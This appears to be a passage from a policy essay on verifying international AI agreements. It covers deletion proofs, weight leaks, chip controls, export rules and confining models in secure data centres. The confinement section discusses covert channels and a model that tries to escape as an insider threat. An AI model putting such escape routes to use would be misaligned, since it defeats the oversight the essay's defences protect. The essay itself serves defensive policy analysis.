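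Inspectors would therefore have to prove that no copies remain. In the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records, so it could not later show that they were gone. A state that deleted a model and told its rivals afterwards would find it at least as hard to prove the deletion was complete.

How much a clean inspection proves depends on how likely inspectors were to find a copy if there was one. If *s* is the suspicion before the search and *d* is the chance of detection, the suspicion that remains after a clean report is

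*s* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *d*)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden copy. If inspectors would find such a copy nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers that estimate to 4%. If they would find it one time in twenty, which is probably too optimistic for a disk in a drawer, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 29%.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

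A party can prove that a particular disk no longer holds a model. An inspector sends the disk enough random data to fill it and then asks for the data back. A two-terabyte disk that returns the same two terabytes of random data has no room for anything else.

No such test can show that the party kept no other copy. Two states could follow the same deletion procedure after one of them had made an extra copy and put it in a safe. Both would take the same steps and send the inspector the same messages, so the inspector could not tell them apart. This is true of any deletion procedure, and better software cannot change it, because copying ordinary data leaves the original untouched.

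Quantum data is different because the laws of physics prevent anyone from reliably copying an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to construct a proof that someone has deleted an encrypted message. Alice, who is sending the message to Bob, encodes random bits in a long row of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. For each qubit, she randomly chooses one of two encodings, which we can call upright and slanted. Reading a qubit in the encoding she used gives her bit, while reading it in the other gives a random answer and destroys the original.

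Alice uses the upright bits to scramble the message and saves the slanted ones as checks. Bob does not know which are which. To delete the message, he reads every qubit as if it were slanted and sends Alice the results. This gives the right answer at every check and destroys the upright bits, without which nobody can unscramble the message. If Bob instead read every qubit as upright in order to keep the message, he would have to guess the checks, and he would pass *c* of them with a probability of only

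(1/2)^*c*

With 100 checks, that is about one chance in 10^30. Bob might also try to cheat on only some of the qubits. Broadbent and Islam prove that the better he can predict the checks, the less he can know about the rest, and they process the upright bits so that partial knowledge of them is useless. The method tolerates some noise and needs only devices that can prepare and measure single qubits.

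The guarantee holds only if Bob gets the key after he has sent the proof. If he has the key and the encrypted message at the same time, he can read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid proof of deletion. Anyone who runs an AI model is in that position, because today's chips need the weights in readable form. The developer also trained the weights on ordinary chips, so ordinary copies existed before the weights could be encoded in qubits.

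The method could at most protect a sealed deposit, such as a backup that a state stores for others and never opens. Even that is far off, because the scheme uses at least one qubit per bit of the message. Mistral Large 4 would need more than 8 trillion qubits, and all of them would have to survive until the state deleted the deposit. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, with cloud storage as a possible use. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses schemes that combine certified deletion with computing on data that stays encrypted. In principle this could let someone use weights without seeing them, but no existing machine could run a trillion-weight model that way.

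### How small risks add up when nobody can recall a copy

The earlier formula for leaks by individuals also works for institutions. With *n* holders and an annual chance *p* for each, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If each holder has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is 18% with one holder and 64% with five. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. To bring the ten-year risk for five holders down to 5%, each would need an annual risk of about 0.1%.

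If there were five holders and the parties could track down every leaked copy within a year, the chance that a leaked copy existed at any given moment would stay just under 10%, however long the treaty lasted. If the parties could not track down leaked copies, that chance would rise towards 100% over time.

If all five used the same security software, one flaw could expose them all at once. In the extreme case, they would leak only together, and the figure for five would be 18%, the same as for a single holder. If their leaks were only partly linked, it would fall between 18% and 64%. The annual chance could also rise as attackers get better AI. And a thief becomes another holder, possibly with worse security than the institution that lost the file.

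### Inspectors who could take the system with them

Inspectors could find more hidden copies if states let them look in more places. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse. An arms control deal has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

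They find this trade-off in Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might have exposed weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

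Copying makes the trade-off considerably worse for AI. An inspector at a missile base may learn where the missiles are but can't leave with one, whereas an inspector who compares the weights of two models could, with enough access, copy the whole system. Inspections meant to find unsanctioned copies could therefore create one. If four other parties gained such access to a model that had a single holder, the number of holders in the leak formula would arguably rise from one to five, which would raise the illustrative ten-year risk from 18% to 64%.

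Inspectors can do some checks without seeing the weights, such as comparing fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe sealed areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved and reveal nothing else. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that better AI tools for analysing inspection data would detect more violations but also let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues find that some proposed methods are more mature than others, and that negotiators will need more research and testing to identify ones both countries accept.

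### Breakout by copying

Nuclear inspections work partly because building a bomb takes time. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials estimated that Iran would need two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted to extend this to a year.

A party that lawfully holds a restricted model but has promised not to run it could break that promise in an afternoon by expelling the inspectors from its data centres and loading the files onto its chips. The other parties would know at once but would have little time to respond. A party with a hidden copy and a hidden server would not need to expel anyone. Training a new frontier model takes weeks or months on a large cluster, so a ban on training gives the other parties much more warning than a ban on running an existing model.

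Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows why speed matters so much. In each period, a state can spend *k* on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what the state gains by arming and *S* the most that the deal can offer it for complying. Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, a deal that relies on the rival's own intelligence can last only if

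[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

For a slow weapons programme with *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the deal lasts if the chance of detection is at least 22%. Copying is fast and almost free, so for a state that already has chips, *λ* is close to 1 and *k* is close to 0. At *λ* = 1, the term containing *τ* disappears and the condition becomes 10 ≥ 40, which is false. The deal then fails however good the monitoring is, because the attempt succeeds before anyone can interrupt it.

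This goes beyond what Coe and Vaynman intended, because they assume that a state makes only modest progress in each period. They also assume that everyone learns immediately when a state has armed. That is doubtful with a hidden copy, so the real situation is worse than the formula implies.

Whoever breaks out of an AI treaty by copying a model still has to put the running model to use, whereas a nuclear breakout ends with a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. They suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. Other states would then have weeks or months to respond, though each month of delay would put them another ten months of ordinary progress behind. If the model were the size of Mistral Large 4, running 10,000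 separate copies would take 80,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. Far fewer would be enough if each copy handled many conversations at once.

### What the other parties could do about a copy

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should happen after someone detects a violation. This question is especially hard for copies, because sanctions punish the holder but leave the copy where it is. A sanctioned government might surrender one disk and keep another, so its rivals would have no good way to decide when to lift the sanctions. Seizing hardware does more, but only until the holder gets new chips.

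Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project. They would start with espionage, then try covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and possibly missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists and could hold AI powers back without lengthy treaty negotiations.

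The threat works better against a large training project than against a copy of a finished model. A training run occupies a known site for months and is fragile enough that a well-placed insider can ruin it. A finished model can be stored on disks in several cities, and rivals would have to destroy every one without knowing how many there were. They could still bomb the data centres that run the model, which would greatly reduce what the holder could do with it for a time. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stealing model weights among the covert steps rivals might take, but doing so would itself create an unsanctioned copy.

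The evidence would seldom be strong enough to justify a missile strike. Even when inspectors have the files, they may struggle to tell a near-copy from an independent model, and most suspicions will concern files that no inspector has seen. A state that does have proof may not want to share it, because revealing how it caught one cheat can leave it unable to catch the next. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma. For example, an agency with a spy in a secret laboratory has good reason to withhold its evidence if sharing it could expose the spy.

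The other parties could also cancel the cheat's advantage by running the restricted model themselves, which requires no search for hidden disks and no attack on anyone's territory. But this would give up the restraint the treaty was meant to secure, and if the model is dangerous whoever runs it, having more parties run it would increase the danger.

### Informants and tolerable doubt

People can reveal what satellites miss, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also promise asylum to informants and their families. Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and interview researchers. *Verifying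 International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes could work even if AI development were split among small clusters, which most physical searches miss.

The leak formula helps inspectors here, because anyone who knows about a secret copy might report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, exposure within five years is practically certain. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. Informants are therefore more useful against large secret programmes than against a few people running a copy on one server.

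The 1% is also far too optimistic for a closed state. Biopreparat had roughly one defector like Pasechnik in several hundred thousand person-years of work. Many employees didn't know what the programme was for, and those who did had few safe ways to tell anyone. Offering asylum and payment might raise the rate a lot, but nobody knows by how much.

Informants can also be wrong or lie, so someone has to check their reports. One way is through challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a state may not refuse, though no member of the convention has ever requested one. Even with a tip, inspectors would find a disk harder to track down than a missile factory, because the holder can carry it away in a pocket before they arrive.

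The strongest objection to Premise 4 is that arms control has never required certainty. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon urge designers of AI agreements not to plan around the worst case. Making full use of a copied model takes chips and people, both of which leave traces, yet some of the fear about copies assumes a cheat who can do so while hiding the model from everyone. Criminal penalties would also deter most private holders from keeping copies, even if they could easily avoid detection.

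How much doubt to tolerate is a political question. Daley recalls the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the Americans asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist's calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

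Drafters of an AI treaty could make the same choice about stored copies. They could forbid parties to run a restricted model above a certain scale and accept that some dormant copies will exist. This would spare inspectors a search they cannot complete, and a state that found an old backup would not automatically be in breach. But whoever held a dormant copy could start using it within hours of getting enough chips, so the treaty's effectiveness would depend on how well it controlled hardware.

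## Enforcing limits on chips instead of on copies

If nobody can find every copy of a model, a treaty can try to control the chips that run it, which is the most common response to the copying problem. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal or switch off, and only a handful of firms can make the advanced ones. Controls on chips work fairly well against the training of new models but much less well against copies of an existing model, because one copy needs only a few chips to run.

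### Why chips are easier to control than files

Developers buy huge numbers of chips because spending on compute has reliably made models more capable and also lets researchers test more ideas, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms produce the fast memory that holds a model's weights while it runs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that so few factories are involved that governments could halt production altogether if they had to.

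The United States already uses these narrow points. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an assessment that the restrictions have mostly succeeded in slowing the spread of the best chips, although some buyers get them through third countries. The rules provide no way to check where a chip goes after the sale or what its owner does with it.

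Chips could help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. Ansari expects software for this check to be ready fairly soon and cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

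A treaty based on chips has to track new chips, monitor registered ones and find any that a state has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking and monitoring would remain manageable even if a dangerous project needed very few chips, since inspectors can follow each chip individually. Finding hidden chips fails first as the number of chips needed falls. With good tracking, inspectors would at least have to search only once, when the treaty began, because no new chips could go missing afterwards.

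### What the draft agreement would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is among the most detailed designs of this kind. The United States and China would each start with a veto. Other states would have a reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, could accept inspections without being a party to the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

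The training limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind AI chips perform. The last column of the table uses the draft's assumption that 16 H100s run at half their theoretical speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Reported in advance and monitored | 7 days to 2 years |
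| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

For runs in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before the run began. The draft isn't quite consistent about needing their agreement, because its commentary describes the band as requiring "reporting but not approval".

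The ban would rule out most of today's leading models. A common rule of thumb for the size of a training run is

FLOP = 6 × parameters used at each step × tokens of text

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives 9.7 × 10^24, almost ten times the limit.

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The state would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

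Companies could keep running existing models in the declared facilities. Inspectors would mainly confirm that nobody was secretly training a new one. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the work an operator had declared. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, since current training methods need chips to exchange much more data than inference does. A facility would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not tell what it was doing with them.

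The draft concedes that it is much easier for inspectors to establish that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Scher suggests software that reads every request and answer and flags forbidden research. But users might disguise their requests, and the software would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster because inference needs so few chips.

### Chips that run only approved models

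Inspectors would have less to watch if chips blocked forbidden models. Scher describes two versions, a blocklist of models that a chip must not run and an allowlist of the only models it may run. Scher thinks an allowlist is the more likely choice because testers cannot reliably rule out dangerous abilities in a model.

An allowlist would also avoid the main weakness of fingerprints. A slightly altered copy of a forbidden model would get past a blocklist, but a chip with an allowlist would reject it because its new fingerprint would not be on the list. However, every harmless fine-tune would need approval too. A chip also has no simple way to recognise a model, since it receives only numbers to multiply. Someone could disguise a model as a weather simulation, so every program the chip ran might need approval.

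*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to build such a chip. A sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which could enforce rules about what the AI chip does. Ansari explains that this processor would inspect the instructions and data going in and out. If anyone broke the seal, the device could erase its secret keys or destroy itself by blowing tiny fuses.

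A cruder design gives each chip a licence that expires. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each stop working without a new authorisation. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A treaty body could use this design to disable stolen chips, but the design would not distinguish one model from another. States might also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could help to switch off.

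None of this is ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that most hardware cannot yet support full on-chip governance. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the approval of individual workloads is two to five years away, and they doubt that anyone could make similar restrictions secure on existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. By that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. MIRI's researchers are more hopeful about adding devices to existing chips. They think this could take one or two years once the devices exist and inspectors know where the chips are.

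The closest precedent is digital rights management, which film and music companies have long used to try to stop devices from playing unauthorised copies. Scher says it has a poor track record. Chips in an inspected data centre would be easier to protect than millions of players in people's homes. But a government with its own chip laboratories might own the chips and try to defeat the protection, which also would not cover older chips outside the system.

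### When the model already exists

A limit on training does not restrict the use of a finished model. According to the draft agreement, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many had published weights, and the draft says it is "not feasible" to prevent people from using them. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant only to stop anyone from improving these models much.

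Even that limit would be hard to enforce against someone with a small private cluster. Sixteen H100s could stay outside the register and would reach the limit in 73 days. They could also run two copies of Mistral Large 4, at eight chips each. The draft allows for lowering the threshold to eight H100s, but that would still permit one copy. The draft already predicts that a threshold of 16 would be difficult to enforce, and smaller clusters would be harder to find.

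*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities of a similar scale, those that occupy thousands of chips for several months. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to govern the running of models. Companies already use the technology behind 15 of them, such as systems that monitor customers' requests. But Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

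Ansari adds that a model's capability depends increasingly on how people run it. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best one. A smaller model used this way may match one that took far more compute to train, and a treaty that measured only training compute would not account for that.

MIRI's researchers reply that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, since governments would otherwise have to control inference too. When they wrote the draft in August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to require controls on inference, but developers have released considerably stronger models since. A treaty that limits only training can achieve less the longer governments wait.

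Chip controls would still limit what a state that broke the treaty could do with a copy. If most of its chips were under inspection, it could run a forbidden model only on the ones it had hidden. This would help if the danger came from millions of AI workers, but not if one copy could find a flaw that could be used to shut down a power grid.

A harsher treaty could destroy the chips and the factories that make them. The draft estimates that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would leave stored copies with very little to run on. The draft does not propose this, on the grounds that the world would lose the benefits of existing AI and that inspectors can track the chips instead.

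### How rebuilding gets cheaper

A treaty could keep every copy of a model secure and still fail if others learned to build an equally good one with fewer chips. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls by about a factor of three each year, thanks to better methods. If a model takes *C* FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take about

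*C* ÷ 3^*t*

after *t* years. The table applies this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, starting from the estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 19 years |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10 days |

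After just over two years, someone could match the model without crossing the draft's ban, and after a little more than six, they could do so without having to report the run. The rate is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues thought the compute requirement might halve every 5 months or only every 14. At the faster rate, it would take about 16 months before someone could match the model without crossing the ban, and at the slower rate nearly four years.

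The calculation probably overstates what a small developer could do. It assumes that better methods also shrink the model enough to train on 16 chips, and that they help small projects as much as large ones. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Scher cites, suggests that some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. Rebuilding a model also takes good data and skilled people. But someone who can distil an existing model may need less compute than the table shows.

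This is why the draft would ban research as well as large training runs. Without such a ban, the clusters that inspectors would have to look for would shrink by two-thirds each year, and according to the draft, only a draconian system could last more than a few years. The ban would cover work on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods that spread training over many small sites.

Researchers can do much of this work with very little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of the time. He estimated from the original papers how much hardware and computation the experiments behind each improvement had used. Scher reports that about half had needed less than the capacity of eight H100s. One example is the transformer, the design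 behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Barnett estimated that they used hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, closed models and any work done after a model's main training run, so developing the ideas used more compute than he measured. But researchers with a tight limit might have managed with less. The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that the typical improvement could need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continues. A limit at that level might slow research by then, although a similar limit would have stopped few of the improvements in his list.

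Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would have trouble knowing which to trust. He also expects that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell to a tenth of its usual pace, matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro without crossing the ban's threshold would take about 20 years instead of two.

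Copying could undo much of the benefit of banning research. A ban is easiest to enforce while the work depends on a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists, whom governments can interview and watch. If a model can do the research, someone with a hidden copy needs fewer specialists. If such a model leaked, governments could therefore lose control of research too.

### Export controls on the weights

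Governments can also restrict the weights by law. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that brought model weights under American export controls for the first time. It would have required a licence to send most countries the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, because anyone could already download an equivalent. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

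The next attempt came on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

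The directive treated the use of a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export, so it applied even though the weights never left the company's control. It did not restrict copying, and it limited access so broadly that it also cut off American customers, who were not its target.

Once a developer has published the weights, there is no service to shut down. Khawam writes that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". American export law generally exempts technology that is already public. That exemption also allowed PGP's supporters to send their printed code to Europe. The obvious chokepoint is therefore the decision to publish, while the developer still has the only copies. After publication, a government can restrict the chips needed to run the model on a large scale, but it cannot do much about a single server that someone already owns.

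National rules also push business elsewhere. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to their control list. Scher calls this the closest precedent for international controls on a kind of software. The controls worked poorly. Some states never joined, others barely enforced the rules, and the Atlantic Council found that spyware firms set up subsidiaries in more permissive countries. For example, the Israeli firm QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales there. An AI developer subject to controls might do the same unless the treaty covered most of the countries it could move to.

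### Using the delay to build defences

If both copying and rebuilding eventually spread a capability, limits on chips and weights can only delay that spread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal on it, and the cost then falls for everyone else. Preventing its spread would therefore require increasingly intrusive checks on smaller and smaller projects. Toner would rather use the delay, or adaptation buffer, to prepare for the capability's spread.

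The trend in efficiency gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts when others have to rebuild a model for themselves:

years = log(original compute ÷ compute that others can afford) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

A group that could afford only a hundredth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run, or around $160,000 of computing, would have to wait about four years to train a model that matched it, if the cost of doing so fell threefold each year. In practice the wait would be much shorter, because the AISI figures on cyber tasks imply that a model of similar ability is free to download within four to seven months. The buffer's length currently depends much more on publication than on the cost of rebuilding, so a treaty that stopped publication and prevented leaks might extend it from months to years.

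Governments and companies would still have to use that time. Anthropic tried to do so by releasing Mythos Preview early to selected companies. For biological threats, governments could require DNA suppliers to screen orders and build systems that detect outbreaks early. That time is easy to waste. When WannaCry struck, many hospitals had not installed Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience instead of nonproliferation. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, no matter who has the technology. They think nonproliferation would need an unrealistic degree of agreement among states, and that even more would be needed as training became cheaper. Like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, they warn that dependence on a few models would make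 society more fragile.

They also think the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter or a web browser can block the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Defenders can use AI too. Software companies already run automated tools to find flaws in their own products, and keeping better tools from them could leave those flaws for attackers to find.

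MIRI's researchers answer in the draft agreement that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that nobody can build an adequate defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get the tools before defenders have fixed their vulnerabilities. They add that a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had thought to prepare for.

Biological attacks are a serious problem for a strategy that relies on resilience. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they still took about eleven months to go from a published genome to approval, and by then the virus had killed well over a million people. Screening and policing can help, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, but a single failure could be enough to start a pandemic.

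On superintelligence, the two sides disagree mostly about what kind of technology AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They doubt that any system will suddenly become too capable for every defence. MIRI's researchers think that one might. In that case, a longer buffer would help only if people used it to make such systems safe or to agree not to build them.

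## Confining an AI system so that its weights stay in one place

Limits on chips do little to stop someone from running one copy on one server, so a treaty that permits a dangerous model has to keep the first unsanctioned copy from getting out. Confinement is the oldest proposal for this. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy called it boxing and asked for research on it in 2018, and the engineering has become much more concrete since then. The strongest designs would make it very hard for an outsider to steal the weights, but nobody has built them, and they would offer much less protection against the government that hosts the model.

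### From leaky programs to boxed AI

The American computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can signal through what Lampson called covert channels, which are side effects not meant for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. A program with no connection to anything else is confined, but few useful programs can work that way.

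In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether people could develop superhuman AI inside a simulated world from which no information leaks. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, since nobody could observe it. Yampolskiy replied in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), which applied Lampson's problem to AI. He defined confinement as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through ordinary or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge has authorised it. Authorised exchanges make the system useful, but each is also a possible leak.

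Confinement can mean keeping thieves out or keeping the system in, and the precautions differ somewhat. Someone who fears only thieves can let the model say anything to its lawful users, but someone who distrusts the model also has to worry that its answers might persuade a user to do something harmful. Preventing copying means keeping the weights in the building in both cases, since a thief and an escaping system would each need to get them out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a model that tries to escape as a kind of insider, and say that the defences against it largely overlap with those against foreign states. The document is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading developers.

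### What a treaty would gain

Many possible treaty rules depend on watching every copy of a model that is running, which is hard when a copy could be on any server in the world. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely. If the weights never leave a few known sites, inspectors don't need to search elsewhere for running copies.

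Inspectors could also check the number of copies by counting chips. Suppose a treaty allowed 100 running copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 for medical research. At four B200s per copy, the site would need 400 chips. If inspectors found 4,000, they would know that the host could run ten times as many copies as the treaty allowed, and they could ask what the other chips were for.

Confinement works only if it begins before training, because a developer that moved a finished model to a secure site could not prove that it had left no copy behind. Confinement is therefore an option only for future models.

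### Five levels of security

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation that interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government (RAND, 2024). It identified 38 kinds of attack that could contribute to a theft and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It used this analysis to derive five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including the measures of the levels below it.

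| Level | Attackers it should withstand | An example of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 20 people able to copy the weights | 2 |
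| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware cap on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection | 8 |

A layer is independent if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were unconnected, two layers would both fail 9% of the time, and eight would all fail less than 0.01% of the time. Real layers are never fully independent, because one corrupt administrator may be able to get through several.

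The gap between the top two levels is large. At SL4, the attackers are state agencies that can each run more than 100 such operations a year. At SL5, the attacks are the few operations that the most powerful governments care about most. Thiergart and colleagues picture such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A model that could decide the outcome of a race between states would attract that kind of effort.

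*Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that leading developers do not publish which level they have reached. It adds that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops, although this is becoming less common. A developer that allows this falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said that they should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not claim that they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. That claim corresponds roughly to SL3. Developers may have improved since, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

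RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

RAND's experts agreed fairly well about the lower security levels but very little about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement would be hard to settle by testing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) says that no commercial testing service can fully imitate such an attacker, so a developer could build everything on the SL5 list and still not know whether it worked.

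### Protecting the weights while chips use them

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but not while a chip is using them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use, through a sealed area inside the chip called a trusted execution environment. Inspectors could use the same kind of area for checks under a treaty. The processor creates the key to the weights inside this area and never releases it. The approved code that runs there can output the model's answers but not the weights. The processor can send outsiders a cryptographic proof of which code it is running.

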